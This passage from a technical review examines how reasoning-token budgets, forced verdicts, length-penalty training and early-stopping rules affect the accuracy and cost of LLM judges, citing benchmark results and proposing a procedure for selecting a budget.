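| Budget (tokens) | Accuracy | Accuracy on hard items | Finished thinking | Gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 81.4% | 64.9% | – | – |
| 128 | 82.7% | 65.8% | 0 of 231 | 9 / 6 |
| 256 | 80.5% | 60.4% | 9 of 231 | 9 / 11 |
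| 512 | 84.8% | 68.5% | 104 of 231 | 17 / 9 |
| 1,024 | 89.2% | 78.4% | 133 of 231 | 24 / 6 |
| 2,048 | 91.8% | 83.8% | 162 of 231 | 28 / 4 |
| 4,096 | 94.8% | 90.1% | 172 of 231 | 35 / 4 |

Budgets up to 256 tokens brought no clear benefit, mostly because the model used its first tokens to restate the task. At 128 tokens, 206 of the 231 traces opened this way, so the limit often cut the model off before any useful reasoning. Other models will have shorter or longer preambles, which is one reason the best budget has to be measured for each judge.

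At 4,096 tokens, the model made 12 errors. It was wrong on one of the 172 items where it finished thinking and on 11 of the 59 where the limit cut it off, so it was still right on 81% of the unfinished items. Some of those items were probably harder, but doubling the limit from 2,048 tokens had let 10 more traces finish and added 7 correct decisions, so a higher limit would probably remove some of the remaining errors.

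Forcing a decision also produced correct verdicts when the model was stuck repeating itself. Three traces at the largest budget repeated the same check until they hit the limit, and the model then chose correctly on all three. A plain cut-off would have left those items without an answer.

The wording of the request mattered much less than the number of tokens. Li and Wagle tried telling the model to state its best answer at the end of its thinking, and also tried adding a sentence to each unfinished trace explaining that time had run out. At 1,024 tokens, the three versions scored between 89.2% and 89.6%. They ran each version once, so differences this small mean little.

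### Letting another model read the unfinished trace

One model can do the reasoning and another can give the answer. Wang and colleagues cut short the reasoning traces of seven solvers on five multiple-choice benchmarks. They gave Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe AI, the question, the options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of each trace. For comparison, they forced the original solver to answer and also gave the same text to GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's decision interface. If a solver had finished before the limit, they kept its answer in every condition.

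| Answer from | No trace | 500 tokens | 1,500 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 68.0% | 73.9% | 75.8% | 76.5% | 77.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna, decision interface | 54.2% | 67.2% | 72.9% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| Original solver, forced | 53.4% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 76.8% |

With no limit, the solvers averaged 76.9%. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, Jev came within about a point of that for an estimated 35% of the cost, and it beat the forced answers by 4.1 points. On the questions that the limit cut off, it led by 8.6 points. The difference in how much text each model received doesn't explain this lead, because Jev still led by 8.0 points on those questions when the solvers also received only the last 1,000 tokens.

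Much of Jev's advantage probably comes from its being better at the questions to begin with. It scored 68.0% without seeing any reasoning, which is higher than the score for forced answers after 500 tokens. Luna started at about the same level as the solvers and led them by only 1.2 points at 1,500 tokens. How the answer is forced may also matter. For two of the solvers, Wang and colleagues' second call presented the trace as the model's own thinking, closed the thinking block and began the answer, instead of quoting the trace in an ordinary message. Without those two, Jev's overall lead shrinks from 4.1 points to 2.9.

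An unfinished trace can also mislead the model that reads it. When Jev read the end of a trace cut 10% of the way through, it corrected a wrong initial answer on 6.2% of questions and abandoned a right one on 3.7%. For completed traces, the figures were 14.4% and 5.2%. The hardest questions still needed the full reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Jev at 1,500 tokens scored 6.3 points lower than the solvers did when they finished reasoning.

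These results concern solvers, so they don't show that a second model can reach a good verdict from a judge's unfinished reasoning. To test this, an operator could give the reader the item, both answers and the end of the judge's trace, then repeat the test without the trace. If the two scores are similar, the reader may as well do the judging alone. A single model at low effort is also worth trying. On four of the benchmarks, GPT-6 Luna used this way cost less than Jev combined with any of the seven solvers and was at least as accurate in 18 of 28 comparisons.

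### Training a judge to finish sooner

Training can shorten a judge's traces so that a token limit cuts off fewer of them. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to do this with judges. Huang and colleagues collected 707 difficult comparisons, and for each one DeepSeek-R1 wrote a long deliberation followed by an explanation that summarized it. The researchers deleted the deliberations and trained their judges on the explanations alone, because they expected a single key factor to be enough to decide most comparisons. This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's RewardBench score from 77.5% to 80.0%, though the gain may come more from the choice of examples than from removing the deliberations.

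A length penalty instead trains the model on traces it writes itself and gives it less reward for long ones. Tarunokusumo and Cunha gave a solver more reward for shorter correct answers and the full penalty for an answer it failed to complete. After this training, the solver's accuracy was 9.2% higher on average than before, and its output was 41.8% shorter.

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, tested how severe the penalty should be for decision models. Their reward for a trace $\tau$ was:

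$$r = S(p_1) - S(p_0) - \lambda \max(0, |\tau| - B)$$

$S$ scores the model's probabilities against the correct answer, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities before and after reasoning, $|\tau|$ is the length of the trace, and $B$ is the budget. Only tokens over the budget are penalized, so with $\lambda = 0.0001$, a trace that runs 1,000 tokens over loses 0.1.

The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The first three columns of figures come from 2,986 held-out decisions similar to the training data. The last column comes from DecisionPivot, a set of paired rule-following and calculation tasks where the model has to get both items in a matched pair right.

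| Training | Accuracy | Mean trace (tokens) | Traces finished within 4,096 tokens | DecisionPivot pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.4% | 1,140 | 89.5% | 60.4% |
| Budget of 512 | 74.6% | 511 | 99.7% | 52.9% |
| Budget of 3,072 | 74.8% | 722 | 99.3% | 59.9% |
| No length penalty | 74.5% | 1,186 | 91.6% | 61.7% |

On the held-out decisions, the 512-token budget cut the length of the reasoning traces by more than half, and accuracy stayed almost the same. On DecisionPivot, accuracy fell by 7.5 points with the 512-token budget but by only half a point with the 3,072-token budget. An operator who tested the shorter budget only on ordinary items would have seen the judge use far fewer tokens but missed the 7.5-point drop.

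The lost accuracy comes from items that need long calculations. Zhuang and colleagues sorted the DecisionPivot items by how long the model had reasoned before the penalty. On items where the model had used 2,048 to 4,095 tokens, accuracy fell by 5.9 points with a budget of 2,048 and by 4.2 points with a budget of 3,072.

However, the same training can improve accuracy for a model that often fails to finish. The 9-billion-parameter version originally completed only 45.9% of its held-out traces, often because it got stuck in loops. With the 3,072-token budget, it completed 93.9%, and its DecisionPivot score rose from 53.3% to 59.9%.

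Training a judge to reason briefly doesn't guarantee that it will finish before the token limit. On DecisionPivot, about a tenth of the 4-billion-parameter model's traces reached the 4,096-token limit even with the 3,072-token penalty. Zhuang and colleagues' software therefore closes the reasoning at the limit and reads the decision from whatever the model has written.

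## Choosing the size of a fixed budget

The right size for a fixed budget depends heavily on what the judge is checking and what it is given to check against, so a budget that suits one kind of item may be wasteful or harmful on another. Laddha and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, because they ran the same small judges at two very different limits across mathematics, science and general reasoning.

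### Ten tokens against 8,192

Laddha and colleagues tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. At each budget, every judge assessed 64,824 answers, 32,412 from each of two other models, the "students". The questions came from eight benchmarks. The three on mathematics were GSM8K (school word problems), GSM-Plus (altered versions of those problems) and MATH (competition problems). Two more covered science. The other three, grouped as general reasoning, were HellaSwag (picking the best ending for a passage), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and TruthfulQA (questions that test for common misconceptions).

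For each item, the judge received the question, the reference answer and the student's solution, and decided whether the student's final answer was correct. The comparison covers 13 of the 16 models, because the other three always reason and used up a 10-token budget before reaching a verdict. Quick verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 judges on mathematics, while reasoned verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 on general reasoning.

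The table shows some of the largest changes in each direction. The last column, calculated from the students' own scores, is roughly the accuracy a judge would get by accepting every answer.

| Judge | Benchmark | Quick verdict | Reasoned verdict | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | WinoGrande | 91.6% | 75.5% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 91.3% | 79.5% | 63.4% |
| Phi-4 | GSM-Plus | 97.0% | 90.3% | 69.7% |
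| LLaMA-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 31.5% | 74.9% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 56.4% | 80.3% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | WinoGrande | 71.4% | 94.6% | 73.0% |

The biggest gain from reasoning, 43 points, was in mathematics, and the biggest loss, 16 points, was in general reasoning. Both run against the overall pattern. They are also of little use for deciding how long a judge should think, because in each case one of the two modes had more or less failed. LLaMA-3.2-1B's quick verdicts were far worse than accepting everything, and LLaMA-3.1-8B's reasoned verdicts on WinoGrande were only slightly better than accepting everything. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B also gained a lot from reasoning, but their quick verdicts were worse than accepting everything too.

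Laddha and colleagues attribute Qwen3-4B's gain on WinoGrande to the step-by-step reasoning needed to resolve pronouns. This isn't very convincing, because the judge was given the correct answer and only had to compare the student's choice with it. Qwen3-8B did this in 10 tokens with 93.8% accuracy.

Whether a judge does better with quick or reasoned verdicts seems to depend on both the task and the judge's ability, though the paper attributes the difference to the task rather than to ability. In the paper's results on mathematics, all seven judges with at least 3.8 billion parameters did better with quick verdicts, while five of the six smaller ones did better with reasoning. On general reasoning, the choice changed average accuracy by less than a point for four of the strongest judges (Phi-4, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B).

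A single benchmark can also dominate the overall average. Phi-4 was the most accurate judge, with 89.6% for quick verdicts and 87.2% for reasoned ones. GSM-Plus, a set of altered word problems, makes up a third of the items and accounts for about 2.2 of the 2.4 points Phi-4 lost by reasoning. An operator whose items don't resemble those problems has little reason to expect the same loss.

### Judges misled by the student's reasoning

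Laddha and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-3B's errors in judging mathematics. Its errors were few and evenly spread with a budget of 10 tokens, but with 8,192 they clustered on problems where the student's reasoning was partly right and the final answer was wrong. The judge followed the student's steps, found them plausible and accepted the conclusion. Laddha and colleagues call this "reasoning sycophancy". Both prompts had told the judge to look only at the final answer and ignore the steps, but a judge that has to explain its verdict has more opportunity to discuss the steps.

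This explanation is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding that judges accept wrong answers more easily when they see the reasoning behind them. However, the paper doesn't count how many errors arose this way, and the results for stronger judges fit the explanation less well. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 lost between 4.4 and 6.7 points on GSM-Plus but less than one point on MATH, even though MATH had more flawed solutions to mislead them (the students got about 37% of answers wrong there, against 30% on GSM-Plus). Perhaps the stronger judges solved the altered problems themselves and trusted their own result over the reference answer, but nobody has tested this.

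An operator can test the explanation with two runs of the judge at the long budget, one with the student's full solution and one with only the final answer. If accuracy recovers without the full solution, leaving it out is the better remedy. This also shortens the prompt and lets the judge keep its reasoning for items that need it.

### What two budgets can't show

The two budgets differed in more than length. Judges were told to answer in one word under the short budget, and to write an explanation followed by a boxed verdict under the long one. For the five Qwen3 judges, the long budget also turned on thinking mode and replaced deterministic decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, with random sampling.

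The change in decoding doesn't explain the result on mathematics. Eight judges decoded deterministically at both budgets, and five of them still did better with quick verdicts. On general reasoning, the same eight split evenly, so the advantage of reasoning there depends partly on the Qwen3 models. The prompt changed for all 13 judges, and its effect can't be separated from that of the extra tokens with these data.

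With only two budgets, the experiment also can't show which length is best. A judge might do better with 200 tokens than with either 10 or 8,192, and the paper lists a test of intermediate budgets as future work. The 8,192-token limit rarely took effect for the best judges, which returned a readable verdict more than 99.8% of the time. In practice, the experiment compared a one-word answer with reasoning that ran to its natural end.

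For the same reason, the paper overstates the saving from a quick verdict when it claims a factor of nearly 800. That figure is the larger limit divided by the smaller, but most traces stop well short of the limit, and the judge has to read the same question, reference and solution in either case.

### The same models without an answer key

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* found that thinking raised the accuracy of small judges on RewardBench by about 10 points, averaged across the benchmark's four categories. The gain was about the same for all three Qwen3 models tested, which had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model judged with thinking on and off, using the same prompt and no reference answer, and saw each pair of answers in both orders.

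Laddha and colleagues tested the same three models with a reference answer, so the gains can be compared. The mathematics column is a simple average of the three benchmarks, and all figures are percentage points gained from reasoning.

| Judge | RewardBench, all categories | RewardBench, mathematics and coding | With a reference, all tasks | With a reference, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +10.1 | +18.8 | +8.5 | +11.1 |
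| Qwen3-1.7B | +10.3 | +21.1 | +1.9 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | +10.5 | +19.0 | +0.3 | −2.6 |

The reference answer is probably the main reason for the difference. A judge that has one only needs to compare two final answers, which takes very little reasoning. Without one, it has to work out which answer is right, as on the factor-of-7 item. This would also explain why model size matters only when there is a reference. The 4-billion-parameter model can match two answers with almost no reasoning, while the 0.6-billion one often fails to and benefits from writing out the comparison. On RewardBench, even the largest of the three models still had a lot to check.

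*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* partly tests this idea by giving the non-thinking judges an answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare against. This raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's average by 6.2 points, more than half the gain from thinking. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge gained 3.3 points and the smallest lost 1.3, so a reference can replace some of the reasoning, but only for a judge able to use it. The paper doesn't report results for the thinking judges with the same reference. Those results would be the most informative, because if the reference makes reasoning unnecessary, thinking should add much less once the judge has it.

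The right budget also depends on the kind of judgment. On safety items, a written rubric helped the two larger models more than thinking did. The 4-billion-parameter judge scored 95.3% with the rubric and 87.7% with thinking, and the 1.7-billion-parameter judge scored 84.5% and 71.7%. Whether a refusal is appropriate depends on a policy, and a judge that hasn't seen the policy can't work it out by thinking for longer. On items like these, an operator should improve the instructions before raising the budget.

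Scoring the quality of a conversation may call for more reasoning than checking an answer. Laddha and colleagues compared judges' scores on 80 conversations with those of two much larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning, which always generates reasoning, had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the larger models, compared with 0.21 for Phi-4. But on 1,600 summaries scored by people, Phi-4 had a slightly higher correlation, 0.52 against 0.48. The two models also differ in training, so this is weak evidence about budgets.

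A reference answer can explain why reasoning doesn't help a judge, but not why it does harm. Phi-4 had the GSM-Plus answer key at both budgets and still scored 6.7 points lower when it reasoned. The two experiments also differ in their prompts, in how they decode without thinking, and in whether the judge assesses one answer or compares two. The size of each effect will remain unknown until someone runs the same judge on the same items with and without a reference, at several budgets.

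### Effort settings in newer models

Newer and larger models also differ in how much they gain from reasoning. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* gave each judge an olympiad problem, a reference solution and a candidate proof, then checked whether the judge passed the same proofs as human graders. Extra reasoning effort did not help Gemini 3.1 Pro but helped GPT-OSS-120B considerably.

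These results don't conflict, because they cover different ranges of reasoning length. Gemini already used about 2,400 reasoning tokens at the lower setting tested. GPT-OSS-120B started from so little reasoning that its score of 0.72 barely beat the roughly 0.685 a judge would get by failing every proof in that sample. Gemini might also have done badly with almost no reasoning, and GPT-OSS-120B might have levelled off well before its highest setting.

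GPT-OSS-120B needed to reason even though it had a reference solution. A correct proof can look nothing like the reference, so the judge has to follow the argument. The need for reasoning seems to depend on how much work remains once the judge has the reference, which is almost none when matching a number but a lot when checking a proof.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six effort settings, which shows the curve much better than two. The judges reviewed recordings of AI agents doing computer tasks, each with about nine subgoals that a language model had drafted and people had checked and corrected. For each step, the judge had to identify the subgoal the agent was pursuing and decide whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress towards it and whether the step completed it. The researchers compared the verdicts of three OpenAI models (GPT-5.6-Sol, the cheaper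 Terra and the much cheaper Luna) with human labels.

The table shows four of the measures. The first three columns of results are F1 scores, and the last is the percentage of subgoals whose final status the judge got right.

| Effort | Sol: subgoal completed | Sol: subgoal feasible | Terra: average of the four judgments | Luna: final status right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.5 | 77.2 | 84.3% |
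| Low | 86.8 | 65.9 | 75.6 | 88.5% |
| Medium | 91.3 | 64.1 | 76.2 | 85.1% |
| High | 93.3 | 65.8 | 77.1 | 84.0% |
| Extra high | 93.8 | 65.3 | 79.3 | 87.3% |
| Max | 94.3 | 61.9 | 80.9 | 91.2% |

With more reasoning, Sol became much better at recognizing completed subgoals, mostly between no reasoning and low effort, but worse at recognizing subgoals that the agent could not achieve. People marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while Sol marked 9.7% with no reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort, so more reasoning made it too optimistic. An operator who used one average for all four judgments would see Sol improve from 74.8 to 82.0 and miss the decline. The size of that decline is a little uncertain because the feasibility score covers only the steps where the judge had identified the right subgoal, and these steps change from one setting to the next.

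Comparing only two effort settings can mislead. Luna's accuracy fell by 4.5 points from low to high effort but rose by 2.7 points from low to maximum, so testing either pair alone would have supported a confident but incomplete conclusion about whether Luna should think more. Some of this movement may be noise, since the paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores.

Terra did slightly worse at low effort than with no reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that too little reasoning may cut a thought process short. Verdicts forced early in a trace are also poor, but an effort setting doesn't normally cut a trace off, so this explanation remains a guess.

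Extra reasoning was cheap for these judges because the recordings were so long. Each task took about 145,000 input tokens, while Sol's output rose from about 2,100 tokens to 12,000. Judging every task at maximum effort cost $250, about a third more than the $189 with no reasoning. For a judge that reads a short question and answer, the same increase in output would make the bill several times larger.

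Running a cheaper model at a higher effort setting can also save money. Terra at maximum effort averaged 80.9 for $155, while Sol at medium averaged 80.1 for $199. Luna at maximum matched Terra at low effort for about a sixth of the price.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* found that judges given the verified answer had almost the same accuracy at low and default effort. Ten models judged 600 answers to very difficult exam questions, and they didn't become noticeably more lenient or strict either. On average, changing the effort level changed 2.0% of a judge's verdicts, and 13.5% on the 47 most disputed items. Without repeated runs at the same setting, it isn't clear how many of these changes were due to chance.

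The reference explanation predicts this result, but the study could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers labelled 553 of the 600 items with the judges' own majority verdict, because at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort agreed on it. On the 429 items where all 60 agreed, every judge is right by definition. If more effort had helped one model notice a mistake that nearly all the others made, the study would have counted the correction as an error. The result supports using low effort to compare answers with a key, but it doesn't show whether low effort is enough when there is no key.

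### A procedure for selecting a budget

None of these studies gives a budget that an operator can copy, but they show that a useful test must compare more than two budgets, report results separately for each kind of task, and use the judge's real prompt. The following procedure meets those conditions.

1. Choose four to six budgets, far enough apart to behave differently, such as no reasoning, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. With a hosted model, use every effort setting the provider offers.
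2. Divide the items into types that the operator can recognize without labels, such as answers with a key and answers without one.
3. Before looking at any results, state a margin, which is the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting for a lower cost. It should be smaller where wrong verdicts are expensive, for instance if the verdicts will train another model.
4. Run every budget on the same items with the same prompt, and record the accuracy, the total cost and any verdicts lost to truncation.
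5. For each type, find the most accurate budget, and then choose the cheapest one whose accuracy is reliably within the margin of it.

The comparison in the last step should be paired, using the same items at both budgets, as in the flip counts. Let $g$ be the number of items that only the cheaper budget got right, $l$ the number that only the best budget got right, and $n$ the number of items. The difference in accuracy is then $d = (g - l)/n$, and its standard error is:

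$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{g + l - \frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}$$

The smaller budget passes if $d - 1.645 \times \text{SE}$, the lower end of a 90% confidence interval, is above the negative of the margin. The test uses this bound rather than $d$ alone because a small or unlucky sample could make a poor budget look safe.

The table applies the procedure to invented data, with 1,000 items of each type and a margin of 2 points.

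| Items | Budget | Mean tokens used | Accuracy | Right only here / only at best | Difference | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a key | None | 15 | 93.2% | 15 / 22 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| With a key | 512 | 340 | 93.6% | 10 / 13 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| With a key | 2,048 | 900 | 93.9% | best | – | – |
| With a key | 8,192 | 1,300 | 92.8% | 12 / 23 | −1.1 | −2.1 |
| No key | None | 15 | 78.0% | 45 / 125 | −8.0 | −10.1 |
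| No key | 512 | 480 | 81.0% | 30 / 80 | −5.0 | −6.7 |
| No key | 2,048 | 1,500 | 85.4% | 24 / 30 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| No key | 8,192 | 3,100 | 86.0% | best | – | – |

For items with a key, the operator can turn reasoning off, because verdicts without reasoning score reliably within 2 points of the best result, which came at 2,048 tokens. For items without a key, turning reasoning off or limiting it to 512 tokens lowers the score far too much, and 2,048 tokens is the smallest acceptable budget.

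If the operator had pooled the two types, the same rule would have selected a budget of 2,048 tokens for every item. That budget gives 89.7% accuracy and uses an average of 1,200 tokens per item. Choosing a budget for each type separately lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, to 89.3%, but cuts average use by more than a third, to about 760 tokens.

A narrow margin needs a fairly large sample. In the proof-grading study, Gemini's two effort settings were equally accurate on 200 proofs but disagreed on ten of them. By the formula above, the lower bound on the difference in accuracy is about −2.6 points, so the lower setting passes with a 5-point margin but fails with a 2-point one. The study used the same kind of test, with a 5-point margin, to compare cheap judges with expensive ones. If 5% of verdicts change and the two budgets are equally accurate, a 2-point margin needs about 340 items of each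 type, and more if the smaller budget is slightly less accurate.

Related items also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The 200 proofs in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* covered only 30 problems, and a judge that misunderstands a problem may misjudge every proof of it. The study therefore repeated its comparisons by resampling whole problems instead of single proofs. An operator with several answers per question should likewise resample whole questions.

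The winning budget should then be retested on new items, because the highest score in any test is partly luck. GPT-OSS-120B led the proof-grading study's 200-item test with 0.875, but this was the best of its four runs, which averaged 0.851. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, it scored 0.842 and fell behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaging a few runs of each budget reduces the effect of luck, and a held-out set shows whether the winning score is still inflated.

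The chosen budget is reliable only for the setup in which the operator measured it. The best budget can change if the operator changes the model, rewrites the prompt or adds a reference answer, which may remove most of the need for reasoning.

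## Stopping when the verdict has stabilised

A fixed budget sets the same token limit for every item of a type, although a judge may need 300 tokens to settle one comparison and 3,000 for the next. A stopping rule adapts to each item by ending the reasoning when more of it seems unlikely to change the verdict.

### The algorithm

Most stopping rules follow the same steps:

1. The judge reasons until it reaches a checkpoint, such as every 250 tokens, the end of a paragraph or the word "Wait".
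2. The program obtains a signal. Usually this is a readout, a provisional verdict taken from a copy of the trace.
3. The program applies the rule, for instance that the last three verdicts must be the same. If the trace fails the test, the judge continues from where it was.
4. If the trace passes, the program closes the reasoning and returns the verdict.

If no checkpoint passes the test, the judge finishes by itself or reaches its maximum budget.

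A survey and audit by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, puts this in a general form. Let $x$ be the prompt and $r_t$ the first $t$ tokens of the trace. Three functions then describe the rule:

$$S(x, r_t) \in \{0,1\}, \qquad u_t = \pi(x, r_t), \qquad d_t = G(u_t, r_t) \in \{0,1\}$$

$S$ equals 1 at a checkpoint, $\pi$ computes the signal $u_t$, and $G$ decides whether to stop. At the first checkpoint where $d_t = 1$, the program adds a closing text $\tau$, usually the marker that ends the model's thinking, and the model $M$ gives its answer:

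$$y \sim M(\cdot \mid x, r_t \circ \tau)$$

The symbol $\circ$ means that the closing text follows the trace. A rule based on repeated agreement also needs the earlier readouts, so the program must store them. The last step samples a new answer, which can differ from the ones that triggered the stop. For a judge, it is safer to return the verdict the readouts agreed on.

### Two traces under a rule of three

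Suppose a judge compares answers A and B, and a program reads the judge's verdict every 250 tokens. A stopping rule ends the judge's reasoning once the program reads the same verdict three times in a row.

| Trace | 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,500 (end) | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | B | A | A | A | A | B | A |
| Second | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |

The rule stops the first trace at 1,000 tokens with the verdict A, which saves 500 tokens and prevents a harmful flip to B. It stops the second trace at 750 tokens, also with A. This saves more tokens but blocks a correction the judge was about to make.

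Both traces have three As in a row, so the rule treats them alike. On a set with equal numbers of these two traces, the rule would save 42% of the tokens and leave accuracy at 50%.

Waiting for several matching verdicts helps because single readouts are noisy. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked solvers for an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B's answer briefly changed and then changed back about twice per trace. Counting a new answer only after it had held for several sentences reduced the average number of changes from 3.6 to 0.6.

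### Signals that the verdict has settled

Agreement is the most direct signal. Dynasor-CoT, a rule for solvers, asks for an answer at fixed intervals and stops after three consecutive matches.

The probability of the provisional answer can allow an earlier stop. This was the idea behind DEER, the rule introduced by Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, and most later papers compare their own rules with it. DEER waits for a word such as "Wait", which often marks a change in the line of thought, and replaces it with a request for the final answer. It then measures the model's confidence in the trial answer, which has $n$ tokens:

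$$C = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max_{v}\, p(a_i = v)\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $p(a_i = v)$ is the probability that token $i$ of the answer is $v$. If $C$ exceeds 0.95, the model stops reasoning and writes its conclusion. Otherwise, the program discards the trial answer and the model continues reasoning. A judge's one-letter verdict has $n = 1$, so $C$ is the probability of the more likely letter, and a judge that gave A a probability of 0.96 would stop.

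A single confident readout may be a passing spike. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*, tested a rule of this kind on hard mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter solver, and its accuracy was 44%, compared with 55% for full reasoning. Their alternative, TRACE, combines agreement and confidence over the last $k$ readouts:

$$\text{Score}(a) = \alpha\,\frac{n_a}{k} + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{c}_a$$

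For each answer $a$, $n_a$ is the number of readouts in the window that gave it, and $\bar{c}_a$ is the model's average confidence in those readouts. Confidence runs from 0, when the probability is spread evenly over the candidate tokens, to 1, when one token has all of it. The usual settings are $k = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.7$, and the model stops when the highest score passes 0.8.

With these settings, three matching readouts out of five are never enough, because the score can't exceed 0.72. Four are enough if the average confidence is above 0.8, and five if it is above about 0.33. For a judge whose only candidate tokens are A and B, those confidence levels correspond to probabilities of roughly 97% and 83% for the chosen token.

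TRACE could get both example traces right. In the first, four of the five latest verdicts are A at 1,250 tokens, so it would stop there if the judge were confident. In the second, no verdict appears more than three times in any window of five, so the judge continues to the end and returns B. The longer window uses 250 more tokens than the rule of three in the first trace and 750 more in the second. TRACE would still fail on the second trace if the judge had confidently repeated A once more before switching to B.

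The best value of $\alpha$ is less clear. Li and colleagues write that more weight on agreement raises both accuracy and token use, but their results show the opposite. When $\alpha$ rose from 0.3 to 0.7, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.5% and its token use fell from about 8,000 to about 6,700.

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Think Just Enough*, use the solver's stated confidence instead of token probabilities. Their program interrupts the solver at each "Wait" and has it describe its confidence with one of ten phrases, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". Reasoning ends when the solver chooses the top phrase. The scale is rather coarse in practice, since most answers fall near the top. Lowering the threshold from "Highly likely" to "Very good chance" hardly changed the results.

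### Predicting the final answer

The model's internal activations offer a signal that needs no readouts while the judge is running. Datta and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden state $h_i$ (the numbers inside one layer of the model) after sentence $i$:

$$m_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

The probe learns the weights $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The training examples come from completed traces, and each is labelled by whether the provisional answer at that point matched the final answer. In use, the model stops as soon as $m_i$ passes a threshold.

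Another approach is to train the model itself to stop. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *SETTLE*, took 1,000 completed traces from a solver and read its answer at up to 40 points in each. They labelled a point "stop" if its answer and every later one agreed with the last:

$$y_j = \prod_{k=j}^{K} E(a_k, a_T)$$

$E$ equals 1 when two answers are equivalent, $a_k$ is the answer at point $k$, and $a_T$ is the answer at the end of the reasoning. Training then makes the model more likely to produce its end-of-thinking marker at "stop" points and less likely to produce it earlier. A penalty keeps the rest of its predictions close to the original model's. Without this penalty, accuracy fell to 0.03%, mostly because the model gave no final answer.

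Both methods use the model's own final answer as the target, whether or not it is correct, so even a perfectly trained method would reproduce a judge's wrong final verdicts. The table shows what each rule would do on the two example traces, assuming the judge is confident enough for TRACE to stop and the trained methods predict perfectly.

| Rule | First trace (A correct) | Second trace (B correct) |
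|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 1,500 tokens, wrong | 1,500 tokens, right |
| Three equal verdicts | 1,000 tokens, right | 750 tokens, wrong |
| TRACE | 1,250 tokens, right | 1,500 tokens, right |
| Probe for the final verdict | 250 tokens, wrong | 1,000 tokens, right |
| Settle | 1,500 tokens, wrong | 1,000 tokens, right |

A perfect probe would stop the first trace at its first readout, because the verdict there, B, matches the final one. Perfect versions of the trained methods would save tokens but never prevent a harmful flip, because they would always return the verdict the judge would have reached without stopping early. An operator with labelled items could train on correct verdicts instead. Brown and colleagues tried the equivalent with a solver and got similar results, but their two sets of labels differed at only 689 of 40,000 points. The difference could be larger for a judge that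 often settles on the wrong answer.

Settle's stopping score helps predict harmful flips. The researchers compared points where the solver already had the right answer and had used the same number of tokens. The score ranked an answer that would last above one that wouldn't about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and for the untrained model.

### What the rules saved

The next table gives results from the papers, all of them for solvers. The Dynasor-CoT figures come from Yang and colleagues, who ran that method for comparison with DEER.

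| Rule | Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, early stop | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal answers (Dynasor-CoT) | Qwen3-14B | 82.8% | 83.6% | 14% |
| Probability of the answer (DEER) | Qwen3-14B | 82.8% | 83.7% | 43% |
| Agreement and confidence (TRACE) | Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 79.3% | 30% |
| Stated confidence | Qwen3-32B | 80.3% | 81.3% | 19% |
| Hidden-state probe | Qwen3-4B | – | less than 2% lower | about 500 per question |
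| Training to stop (Settle) | Qwen3-4B | 95.2% | 94.7% | 40% |

The table can't rank the methods because the questions differ from row to row. The Settle row covers only MATH-500, where the solver reached a correct answer and never changed it in 88% of traces, typically about a fifth of the way through. With the same training, Settle lost 2.6 points on AMC competition problems and 3.7 on Minerva, another mathematics set, but gained 3.8 on olympiad problems.

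Learning when to stop worked much better than a tight token cap. Capping the untrained solver at 4,096 tokens gave 87.7% accuracy using 3,115 tokens on average, while Settle reached 94.7% with 2,904.

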